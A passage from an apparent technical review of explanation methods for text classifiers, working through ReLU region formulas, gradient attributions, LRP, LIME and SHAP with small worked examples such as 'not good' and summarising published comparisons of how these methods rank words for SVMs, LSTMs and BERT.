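Even those can be very numerous. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 40 units on about 7,900 credit records with 35 features each. The records fell into 7,423 regions, so most records had their own formula. In 98.2% of the regions, there was only one record or all records had the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the formulas from such small regions unreliable as summaries of the data, but the formulas still describe exactly what the network computes for those records.

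Formulas from larger regions may also fail outside those regions. On artificial data of two concentric rings of points, the formulas of the five largest regions separated the classes fairly well within their own regions, with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.92. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Over the whole dataset, all five had an AUC within 0.01 of chance.

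Neither experiment used text. But a bag-of-words model has tens of thousands of inputs, so a wide MLP probably puts almost every review of any length in its own region. Training can reduce the number of regions in use. Chu and colleagues trained small networks to tell pictures of ankle boots from bags. When they forced the weights to be non-negative and mostly zero, the number dropped from 78 to 3, and test accuracy stayed at 99.9%. For coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart, it only dropped from 23 to 18.

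### From coefficients to word scores

Gradient times input turns the coefficients into attributions by multiplying each input by the slope of the score at this text:

attribution of word i = x_i × ∂z/∂x_i

In a ReLU network, the slope is the word's coefficient in the current region. For "good" alone, the attributions are 2 for "good" and 0 for "not", which add up to the score. For "not good", each word gets −2, a total of −4, although the score is −2. The missing +2 is the constant in the region's formula. It comes from the −1 inside h2, multiplied by the output weight of −2, and it belongs to neither word. A display that only colours the words would leave it out. In a wide MLP, this constant can combine the biases of hundreds of units, so an accurate explanation should list it separately.

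Integrated gradients avoids the leftover. It averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′, usually an empty text, to the real input x:

attribution of word i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On the path from the empty text to "not good", h1 stays off and h2 turns on halfway. The slope for each word is therefore 0 for the first half and −2 for the second, so each word gets an attribution of −1. The total is −2, which equals the difference between the scores of the text and the baseline. However, the path runs through inputs that no text contains, such as 0.6 of a "not", and a different baseline can give different attributions.

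Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. If unit j has relevance R_j, the basic rule passes this much to input i:

R_(i←j) = (h_i w_ij / z_j) × R_j, with z_j = Σ_k h_k w_kj + b_j

Here h_i is the value of input i, w_ij the weight connecting it to unit j, and b_j the unit's bias. For "not good", h2 receives the whole score of −2. Its sum of 1 comes from 1 for "good", 1 for "not" and −1 for the bias, so the words get −2 each and the bias gets +2. Gradient times input gives the same numbers. The basic rule always matches it in a ReLU network if the rule starts from the score z, because a unit that is on outputs exactly z_j, so the division cancels out and leaves the input times the slope. Other versions of LRP add a small number to the denominator for stability, or treat positive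 and negative shares differently.

For "not good", then, the options look like this:

| Method | "good" | "not" | Amount still needed to reach −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Basic LRP | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Integrated gradients, from an empty text | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Effect of deleting only that word | −2 | −4 | +4 |

All of these rows are correct. Deletion assigns more to "not" because removing the word switches h1 back on and moves the text into another region, where the slope at the starting point no longer applies.

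LRP was used on images before Arras and colleagues applied it to text in 2016, to explain a CNN that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Early work on text treated every number in a word's vector like a pixel and added up their relevance to score the word. In *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) instead stop at the pooled values of a CNN. They assign each value's relevance to the phrase that produced it, and add the relevance together if several filters selected the same phrase. This works with any number of layers after the pooling.

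They also changed the rule because they found it could reverse signs. In their example, four inputs contribute −3, 2, 1 and −1 to a sum of −1. Dividing by the sum gives the first input a share of 3, as if it were the strongest support. They instead divide by the total of the absolute values, 7, which gives −0.43. However, the reversal is only harmful if the shares are then multiplied by a positive number, such as a predicted probability. Multiplying by the sum itself, −1, restores all the signs, so starting from the log odds would have solved the problem. Under the new rule, the four shares add up to about −0.14 instead of 1, so the word or phrase scores no longer add up to the output.

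### Sufficient and necessary sets

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze define two terms for phrases in a CNN to show how much of the evidence the classifier needed, which a ranked list of scores doesn't show. Both definitions involve switching phrases off, which means setting the pooled values of all filters that selected them to zero. A *sufficient set* is a group of phrases supporting the predicted class that preserves the prediction when all other supporting phrases are switched off. Phrases that count against the class stay on, whereas earlier work on sufficient subsets of the input removed everything outside the subset. A *necessary* phrase is a supporting phrase that changes the predicted class when it is switched off.

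To find a sufficient set, their algorithm removes the supporting phrases one at a time, starting with the least relevant, until the class changes. For the question "how far is it from Denver to Aspen?", one of their CNNs correctly predicted that the answer would be a number. Several phrases supported this, including "denver" and "from denver", but "far is" and "how far is" were sufficient. For "How tall is the building?", "how tall" was sufficient and no phrase was necessary.

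The sets also exposed an error. A sentiment model trained on only 2,250 sentences classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, with "not" as both sufficient and necessary. When Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze deleted "not", the prediction became positive, with "very realistic" as both sufficient and necessary. They suggest adding training sentences that use "not" in similar contexts.

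The definitions carry over easily to words in an MLP, because setting a count to zero is the same as deleting the word and there is no word order to disrupt. The invented classifier labels "not good" as negative. Without "not" the score is +2, and without "good" it is 0, an even chance. Both words are therefore necessary, and only the pair is sufficient. This describes the prediction better than any row of the table above, because the two words produce it together. The greedy search is less dependable than the definitions because it ranks phrases by their individual relevance, which can mislead when the hidden layer combines them. It also returns only one sufficient set, even if there are others.

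### What queries add when the weights are available

*Explainability in Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Mersha, Bitewa and colleagues, 2024) uses LIME to explain the predictions of an MLP that classifies posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. For one post, LIME gave "rutgers", the name of a university, a high weight as evidence for the group on Christianity. Mersha and colleagues attribute this to how often the word appears in that group's posts. The finding is useful because the university has nothing to do with the topic. But Mersha and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can't explain why a word has a high weight.

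Examining the network's weights could have answered part of that question. If the hidden units were ReLUs, the exact coefficient of "rutgers" for this post is the inner sum in the general formula, and its terms show which hidden units contribute to it. Mersha and colleagues describe the input as word counts in one place and as averaged word vectors in another, but a word's contribution can be computed exactly in either case. With averaged vectors, each word contributes the dot product of its vector and the region's coefficients, divided by the number of words in the text.

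Querying the classifier is still useful, because coefficients reliably predict the effect of a change only when it leaves every unit in its current state. In "not good", the coefficient of "not" predicts that deleting the word will raise the score by 2, but running the classifier on "good" shows that the score rises by 4. Anyone who has the weights can also run this test.

LIME's linear fit is harder to justify here. An ordinary least-squares fit to the four possible texts in the example (including the empty one) gives "good" a weight of 0 and "not" a weight of −2, with a constant of 1, and misses every score by 1.

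Chu and colleagues observed the same problem on 600 test images per task. The predictions of LIME's linear models differed slightly from the network's for boots and bags, and greatly for coats and pullovers, where they sometimes fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The region formulas matched the network every time. They were also more consistent, since for about half of the images, the most similar image had an identical explanation. That advantage would probably shrink in a wide text MLP, where few texts share a region.

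Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze found that LIME and their version of LRP ranked the words in two sentences almost identically. Their CNN classified one of these sentences, "any grandmother can make a roasted chicken better than this one", as positive. They criticize LIME for giving "can" a small score when none of the CNN's filters had selected the word. But the score may reflect a real effect, because deleting "can" puts "grandmother" next to "make", and a filter could respond to the new phrase.

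### How accurate a wide MLP is

An exact reading is worth more if the model is good enough to use. Galke and Scherp tested their wide MLP on four topic datasets and one of film reviews. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the figures for logistic regression and the two graph networks taken from other papers:

| Model | 20 Newsgroups | Reuters news, 8 topics | Reuters news, 52 topics | Medical abstracts | Film reviews |
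|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.7 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 61.1 | 76.3 |
| Wide MLP | 83.3 | 97.3 | 93.9 | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| TextGCN (graph network) | 80.9 | 94.0 | 89.4 | 56.3 | 74.6 |
| HyperGAT (graph network) | 86.6 | 97.1 | 95.0 | 69.9 | 78.3 |
| BERT without word positions | 81.5 | 97.4 | 94.7 | 65.2 | 80.4 |
| BERT | 87.2 | 98.0 | 96.2 | 71.5 | 86.6 |

The graph networks link words and documents that occur together, then use those links to classify. The MLP outperformed TextGCN, one of these networks, on all five datasets. A second hidden layer lowered the MLP's accuracy on four of them, and pretrained word vectors lowered it on all five. The best version is also easier to explain, because it has a single hidden layer and takes words as its inputs.

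BERT's lead over the MLP was less than one point on the easiest topic task and about ten on film reviews. Word order seems to account for much of the difference. When Galke and Scherp disabled BERT's position codes during fine-tuning, it lost six points on the reviews and fell behind the MLP on 20 Newsgroups. Some of the loss may have occurred because BERT had learned to rely on those codes in pretraining.

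The hidden layer improved sentiment classification on film reviews by only 0.4 points over logistic regression, although an MLP can learn units like h2 that respond to "not" and "good" together. Perhaps the 7,108 training sentences contain too few examples of each such pair. For this dataset, a linear model is about as accurate and much easier to explain, because the same weights apply to every text.

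Later comparisons show a similar split between topics and sentiment. Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, a review since updated to cover methods up to May 2026, added datasets on which a text can have several labels. They scored each text by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels found. On Reddit comments labelled by emotion, an MLP that gave rarer words more weight scored 40.1, against 54.2 for BERT. On economics papers with 5,661 possible subject labels, the same MLP scored 45.4, against 42.1 for BERT. They suggest that a model trained from scratch may cope better with thousands of rare labels. Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, tested no MLP, but their linear SVM also beat BERT on 20 Newsgroups and trailed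 it by more than ten points on film reviews.

Small differences in such tables deserve little weight, because results for the same model vary a lot between papers. Scherp and colleagues found accuracies for the standard BERT model on the medical abstracts ranging from 60.5%, which is below the wide MLP's accuracy, to 73.5%. They suspect that poorly chosen training settings caused the low figures.

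## How LIME works, checked on models whose answer is known

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as a way to explain any classifier. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas computing the exact formula for an MLP's prediction requires the network's weights. The clearest test of LIME's scores is to run it on a classifier simple enough that the correct explanation is already known.

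### The procedure

For a text with d distinct words, LIME works as follows:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d at random, then delete s randomly chosen words. A word that occurs several times disappears everywhere at once.
2. Send the altered text to the classifier and record the probability y that it gives to the class of interest.
3. Give the altered text a weight π, which is larger the closer the text is to the original.
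4. Repeat this many times, then fit a linear model that predicts y from the words that are present.
5. Report the coefficients of the most important words as their attributions.

The LIME documentation gives the default settings for text: 5,000 altered texts, an exponential kernel on the cosine distance with a width of 25, and an explanation of ten words. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the software multiplies the distances by 100, so the width of 25 is a bandwidth ν of 0.25 on the ordinary scale. They also show that the weight depends only on how many distinct words are missing:

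π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

The review "A slow start, but not bad at all" has eight distinct words. At the default bandwidth, LIME gives a weight of 0.97 to a version with one word deleted, 0.50 to a version with four deleted, and 0.04 to a version with seven deleted.

Let z_ij be 1 if word j is present in altered text i and 0 if it is not. LIME chooses the constant β_0 and the coefficients β_j that minimize

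Σ_i π_i (y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ‖β‖²

The first term is a weighted sum of squared errors. The second is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau note that λ is 1 by default, which hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words. Without the penalty, the solution is the standard one for weighted least squares:

β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Z holds the z_ij and a column of ones for the constant, W has the weights on its diagonal, and y lists the classifier's outputs.

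The sample is only loosely local. Since s is equally likely to be any number from 1 to d, the altered versions of the example review are missing, on average, four and a half of its eight words. The kernel reduces the influence of the texts missing the most words but doesn't remove it. Many of the altered texts are also unlike anything a person would write, which matters more for BERT than for a model that only counts words.

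### A linear classifier

The table compares the weights of the linear bag-of-words model from the first section with LIME's coefficients for the example review. The LIME coefficients are the values it approaches as the number of samples grows, with the default bandwidth and no limit on the number of words.

| Word | Weight in the model (log odds) | LIME coefficient (probability of "positive") |
|---|---|---|
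| "bad" | −1.6 | −0.24 |
| "slow" | −0.9 | −0.13 |
| "not" | −0.4 | −0.06 |
| "but" | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| "all" | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| "a", "start", "at" | 0 | −0.002 each |

LIME ranks the words correctly, gives the right sign to every word the model uses, and produces coefficients close to proportional to the model's weights. The coefficients can't match the weights exactly, because LIME fits probabilities while the model adds up log odds. The same mismatch gives the three unused words small nonzero coefficients.

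With enough samples, LIME ranks the words of such a classifier correctly at any bandwidth. For every altered text that contains "slow" but not "bad", there is another with "bad" in place of "slow". LIME gives the two texts equal weight, and the classifier always gives the second a lower score. The same holds for any two words with different weights.

### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar test on trained models. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and trained logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words for any one review. They counted how many of these words appeared in a ten-word explanation. LIME's explanations, here made with 15,000 altered texts, included more than 90% of those words on average for both kinds of model and both datasets.

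A greedy method, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed, did much worse on the trees. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output. LIME deletes many words at once, so it can detect a word even when another word hides its effect.

Recall is a lenient measure, though. If a tree used only four words to classify a review, a ten-word explanation that contained all four would score 100%, even though the other six were irrelevant. Recall also does not depend on the signs or sizes of the coefficients.

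A second experiment did depend on the sizes. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those words were removed. A simulated user tried to identify these predictions by removing the marked words from LIME's linear model and checking whether its output changed. LIME gave the best F1 on all four classifiers tested, including a random forest on averaged word vectors, which has no weights a person could usefully read.

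They also showed that an explanation can expose a bad model. A support vector machine distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. A version trained without many of these words did better on the web pages (69.0%) but worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%).

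Crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers were good at picking the one that would do better on the web pages. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning marked words they thought the weaker classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this took under 11 minutes per chain of workers and improved the classifier's accuracy on the web pages.

LIME's main limitation, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged, is that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text being explained.

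### "Not good"

In the earlier MLP example, a linear fit missed the scores of "not good" and all its altered versions. Such a fit can also get the direction of a word's effect wrong. Suppose another classifier gives these probabilities of "positive" for the same four texts, and LIME weights them equally:

| Text | Classifier | LIME's linear model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
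| "good" | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.25 | +0.15 |

The best fit has a constant of 0.65 and coefficients of +0.1 for "good" and −0.5 for "not". It is wrong by 0.15 on every version. More samples would not help, because the fit already uses every possible text.

Deleting "good" from the full text raises the probability of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.3, so in this text the word counts against "positive". Yet this explanation gives "good" a coefficient of +0.1, slightly in favour of "positive", because the coefficient averages two opposite effects that the explanation doesn't show separately. Adding "good" to the empty text raises the probability by 0.4, and adding it to "not" lowers it by 0.2.

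The LIME software gives some warning by returning R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model accounts for. Here R² is 0.74, which is clearly below 1 but wouldn't alarm many users. They couldn't tell from it that the sign of "good" is wrong for the text they are reading.

### SHAP and its weighting

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its scores from game theory. Let v(S) be the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are present, and M the number of words. The score of word i is its Shapley value:

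φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. Equivalently, one can add the words to an empty text in every possible order and average the change from adding word i. "Not good" has two possible orders. "Good" contributes +0.4 if added first and −0.2 if added second, so its score is +0.1. "Not" contributes −0.2 if added first and −0.8 if added second, so its score is −0.5.

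The coefficients are the same as before, but the constant is now 0.5, the output for the empty text. Adding them to the constant gives exactly 0.1, the classifier's output for the full text. The error is now in the one-word texts, where SHAP's linear model is 0.3 too low.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the model's output for the text.
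- Missingness: a word that isn't in the text gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a word's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other words are present, its score doesn't fall.

They also showed that a LIME-style regression yields these values if it drops the penalty and gives each altered text with k words left the weight

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

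where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of M. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full one, which forces the linear model to match the classifier on both. Lundberg and Lee call this version Kernel SHAP, and criticize LIME for choosing its own kernel heuristically.

The difference between the two methods is less obvious than the formulas suggest, because LIME's sampling also acts as a weighting. There are only eight ways to delete one word from the example review but 70 ways to delete four, and LIME draws both groups equally often. The table shows the total influence of each distinct text, relative to a text with one word deleted:

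| Words deleted (of 8) | LIME, default settings | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | must match exactly |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.003 | must match exactly |

LIME and SHAP weight the samples fairly similarly up to four deletions. Beyond that, SHAP gives a text with only one word left as much influence as a text with only one word missing, while LIME gives the text with one word left almost no influence. LIME also gives very little influence to the original text, which it includes only once among the 5,000 samples, so its linear model can fail to match the prediction it is supposed to explain.

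Lundberg and Lee argue that SHAP also agrees better with human intuition. In one user study, they asked participants to explain a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. For a score of 2, SHAP gives each symptom +1, and the participants' answers were much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's. This agreement is evidence that SHAP's scores are plausible, but not that they are faithful. The example has the same structure as "not good", in that removing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5. A doctor who read "+1 for cough" as the effect of curing the cough would therefore be badly misled.

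The three properties don't determine what v(S) means either. Someone must still choose, for instance, whether to delete the missing words or replace them with others, and different choices give different Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that all of them make assumptions, and recommend that studies report those assumptions along with the scores.

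### What Mardaoui and Garreau proved

Before 2021, evidence that LIME worked on text came from experiments. Mardaoui and Garreau gave the first mathematical analysis of the text version, using the default procedure without its word-selection step.

The first result is that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, and these values depend only on the classifier, the text and the bandwidth. When the bandwidth and the number of distinct words are both large, a word's value is proportional to the difference between the classifier's average output on altered texts that contain the word and the typical such average for the text's words.

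The second result is that these values are linear in the model. If a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, its explanation is the sum of their explanations:

β(f + g) = β(f) + β(g)

A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees. Similarly, the log odds of a one-layer CNN are a sum of one term per filter, so LIME's explanation of the log odds is the sum of its explanations of those terms. This does not hold when LIME is applied to the CNN's probabilities, as it usually is, because a probability is not a sum of the filters' contributions.

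Linearity lets Mardaoui and Garreau work out LIME's coefficients for complicated models from simple pieces. The simplest piece is a model that returns 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if not. LIME gives that word a coefficient of exactly 1 and every other word 0. So if a model's output is a weighted sum of word indicators, LIME recovers all the weights.

Their linear models are slightly different, because they read TF-IDF values. These are word counts that give more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection, rescaled so that each text's vector has a length of 1. For a model that multiplies the value φ_j of word j by a weight λ_j, LIME's coefficient is approximately

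β_j ≈ 1.36 × λ_j × φ_j

The factor of 1.36 arises because deleting some words makes the rescaled values of the others larger. It is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect their order. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the formula for a very large bandwidth, but the formula also matched 100 runs of LIME at the default setting.

A model's rule can also require several words together, such as returning 1 if a review contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. For the example review, at the default bandwidth, the formula gives "not" and "bad" 0.66 each, and each of the other six words −0.01. This explanation is useful because deleting either "not" or "bad" changes the output from 1 to 0. The linear model is still inexact, as it predicts 0.86 for the full review instead of 1.

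Small decision trees are sums of such rules. One of Mardaoui and Garreau's trees returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review that contains all three words, with all altered texts weighted equally, LIME's coefficients are about 0.7 for "food", which is sufficient by itself, and 0.2 for each of the other two. Removing one word at a time would reveal none of the three, because no single deletion changes the tree's output. LIME's results on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words agreed closely with the theory.

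### How many samples

The theorem about convergence comes with a bound on the number of samples needed, and the bound is enormous. Apart from constants and a logarithm, it grows with

d⁹ × e^(10/ν²) / ε²

where ε is the permitted error. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies it by more than 500. Take a text with 30 distinct words, outputs between 0 and 1 and the default bandwidth. To guarantee with 95% probability that the coefficients are within 0.1 of their limits, the full formula demands more than 10⁹⁵ altered texts. LIME uses 5,000.

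Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the theorem's dependence on text length is too pessimistic, and their experiments support them. With 5,000 samples, the coefficients stayed close to the predicted values and were not visibly less accurate for a review with 52 distinct words than for one with 29. With only 50 samples, the explanations varied wildly. The default of 5,000 is therefore probably adequate for reviews of this length and models this simple, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

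LIME can also give small nonzero coefficients to words that the model ignores, such as the −0.01 in the example above. Garreau and von Luxburg had shown that LIME gives unused inputs a coefficient of zero for tabular data, but Mardaoui and Garreau couldn't prove this for text. A user who sees ten words with small coefficients therefore can't tell which of them the model uses.

### The choice of bandwidth

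The bandwidth is a more practical concern. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Two users with different bandwidths could therefore report opposite roles for the same word in the same prediction. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

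The text "not good" shows how such a reversal can come about. With equal weights, which correspond to a very large bandwidth, "good" gets +0.1. If LIME uses each of the four versions once but weights them with its default kernel, the empty text has almost no influence. The linear model can then fit the other three versions nearly perfectly, and the coefficient of "good" becomes −0.2, exactly the effect that the word has in the full text. The sign changes at a bandwidth of about 0.66. (In a real run, the result also depends on how often LIME draws each version.)

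Both coefficients are correct. The positive one is the average effect of "good" over all contexts that LIME can create by deletion, and the negative one is its effect next to "not". In a purely additive model the two effects are equal, so the bandwidth matters only if words interact or the output scale is curved, as when log odds are converted to probabilities. A coefficient that changes sign with the bandwidth therefore indicates that one number is not enough to describe the word's effect.

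The problem also occurs in other implementations and with data other than text. The documentation of ELI5, another software package that includes LIME, warns that a different neighbourhood size can produce opposite explanations. *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that small changes in the bandwidth could considerably alter LIME's coefficients on a dataset of 1,000 German credit records, and pointed out that real applications have no known true importance to guide the choice of bandwidth.

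Some later variants choose the bandwidth automatically. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of these variants, describes OptiLIME, which tries to balance stable explanations with a close fit. The two goals conflict because a narrow kernel gives most samples almost no weight, so the result depends on only a few. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to set the bandwidth. An automatic method may make the results more reproducible, but the user still has to decide whether to measure the effect of "good" on average or after "not".

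### From simple models to BERT

Passing these tests shows that the sampling and the regression work as intended, and that LIME doesn't assign large effects to words that a simple model ignores. Some of this carries over to BERT. The convergence argument requires little more than a bounded output for every altered text, and BERT's probabilities are bounded, so LIME's coefficients will settle with enough samples. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) extends the analysis to a classifier with one layer of attention.

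In a linear model each word has one weight, which LIME can get right or wrong. In BERT the effect of "good" can depend on every other token in the text, so there may be no single correct weight to recover. LIME will still return one number, which averages the word's effect over the altered texts it creates. A high R² would suggest that this average is a reasonable summary for the text, and a low R² would suggest that it isn't. But even a high R² applies only to those altered texts, which are missing about half their words on average.

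LIME's default way of deleting words was also designed for models that ignore word order. It removes every occurrence of a word together, even though one "not" in a review may cancel "bad" and another may cancel "good". In the documentation, LIME's developers recommend a different setting for classifiers that use word order, such as CNNs and BERT. This setting treats each position separately and replaces the deleted word with a placeholder.

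After running LIME, an investigator can check the coefficients without relying on the linear model by deleting each of the top words from the original text and comparing the change in the output with the word's coefficient. A ten-word explanation takes only ten more queries, compared with the 5,000 that LIME has already used. Those 5,000 can be expensive if the classifier is behind a paid API. A disagreement, like the one for "good" in "not good", shows that the word's effect depends on its context, but it doesn't prove that LIME has failed.

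Researchers can also train a complex model for which part of the answer is known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes inserting an artificial word into some of the training texts and letting that word determine their labels. A second model is trained on the original data for comparison. If the model trained on the altered texts is accurate on new texts that contain the artificial word, it must have learned the shortcut, and a good explanation should rank that word at the top. Unlike a test on a linear model, this tests a method on the kind of network that people want to explain. But a single word that decides the label is the easiest case for LIME, since its effect hardly depends on the rest of the text. A method could therefore find every artificial word and still give the wrong sign to "good" in "not good".

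## The same reviews given to simple models and to BERT

When an artificial word decides the label, researchers know one fact about a complex model. They have no such fact for an ordinary review, but they can give the same review to BERT and to simpler classifiers and compare the words that the explanations pick out. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) did this in *Many Faces of Feature Importance* with three collections of English text: 12,000 Yelp reviews, single sentences from film reviews (the standard SST dataset), and 1,200 hotel reviews, some genuine and some invented by paid crowd workers. Researchers have also used the hotel reviews to test whether explanations help people.

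The simplest classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up one weight per word. The others were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees; an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order and updates an internal state at each one; and BERT. The LSTM had an attention layer that averaged its states before the output. These are the accuracies in per cent:

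| Model | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences | Hotel reviews (genuine or fake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 92.3 | 80.8 | 86.3 |
| Boosted trees | 88.8 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
| LSTM with attention | 93.9 | 82.6 | 88.4 |
| BERT | 95.5 | 92.2 | 90.9 |

Each model also has a built-in measure of a word's importance. For the SVM, Lai and colleagues used the absolute value of the word's weight. For the trees they used how much the training error fell when a tree split on the word, and for the LSTM the word's attention weight. For BERT they used the last layer's attention from the marker at the start of the text to the word, averaged over the 12 heads. They then applied LIME and SHAP to all the models.

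Using attention weights in this way was already controversial. Jain and Wallace had argued earlier in 2019 that attention is not explanation, partly because very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion after erasing parts of a network's intermediate results. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can count as an explanation, depending on whether explanations must be faithful or only plausible.

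### Measuring the overlap

To compare two lists of top words, A and B, Lai and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number of different words on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. One of their examples is a favourable Yelp review of a burrito restaurant. These are the ten words with the highest built-in importance:

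- SVM: "sauce", "seating", "park", "prepared", "even", "always", "can", "fresh", "quick", "favorite"
- BERT: the full stop, "ingredients", "relatively", "quick", "places", "enough", "dinner", "typically", "me", "i"

Only "quick" is on both lists, which contain 19 different words between them, so the similarity is 1/19, or 0.05. LIME's lists for the same two models share "and", "fresh" and "favorite", which gives 3/17, or 0.18. The same calculation for other pairs of models gives:

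| Pair of models | Built-in importance | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and boosted trees | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| SVM and LSTM | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| SVM and BERT | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Boosted trees and BERT | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| LSTM and BERT | 0.33 | 0.25 |

One review is weak evidence, but most of this table matches what Lai and colleagues found over whole datasets. The SVM and the trees shared more top words with each other than with the neural networks, whichever method produced the lists. LIME and, to a lesser extent, SHAP made different models look more alike than the models' built-in measures did.

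Several of their other expectations were wrong. The overlap was not much higher for short lists of important words than for long ones, though they had thought most approaches would at least agree on the top one or two. On the film-review sentences, the top one or two words of the trees and the LSTM overlapped less than randomly chosen words would have. Two models that gave a review the same label did not reliably share more words than two that disagreed. Longer texts generally had lower overlap.

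### Shared evidence or a shared bias

LIME makes an SVM and BERT look more alike, perhaps because they really do respond to the same words and the built-in measures hide this. A weight, a reduction in training error and an attention weight are different quantities, so two models that used a review's words in exactly the same way could still get different lists. LIME measures the same thing for every model, which is how the output changes when words are removed. Lai and colleagues lean towards this explanation, noting that LIME depends only on what a model predicts and not on how it works. In the burrito review, "fresh" and "favorite" are on LIME's lists for all four models. BERT's attention list has neither, although it includes a full stop. A classifier with 95.5% accuracy is unlikely to have made less use of "favorite" than of the full stop.

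The likeness may instead come from the explainers. LIME and SHAP describe every model as a sum of separate word effects, so if BERT differs from the SVM mainly in how it combines words, as in "not bad", both methods average out much of the difference. LIME may also rank certain words highly whatever the model. In the burrito review, "and" is on all four LIME lists but only one of the built-in lists. It occurs three times in the review, and LIME by default deletes all copies of a word together, which would give frequent words larger effects. Lai and colleagues also found that the top words from LIME and SHAP were usually closer to the text's overall mix of parts of speech than the built-in top words were, as would be expected if some of the LIME and SHAP words were there by chance or because they were common.

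However, the additive form can't be the whole explanation. Lai and colleagues predicted that LIME and SHAP, which share this form, would produce similar lists for the same model, but found that LIME's lists were often no closer to SHAP's than to the built-in ones.

The SVM allows a partial check on LIME because its weights are known. For the burrito review, LIME's list shares only five words with the ten that have the largest SVM weights, a similarity of 0.33, even though LIME ranks a linear classifier's words correctly when it has enough samples and the classifier's probabilities. Neither condition was fully met here. The SVM returned only labels, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME 0.999 or 0.001 instead of a probability, and they used 1,000 samples instead of the default 5,000. The ranking by SVM weight also ignores how often a word occurs in the review, which may be why "the", which occurs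 four times, is only on LIME's list.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A high overlap between LIME's word lists for an SVM and for BERT is reasonable evidence that deleting the shared words affects both models, but weak evidence that they would treat a new combination of those words the same way.

### A CNN, an LSTM and BERT under the same tests

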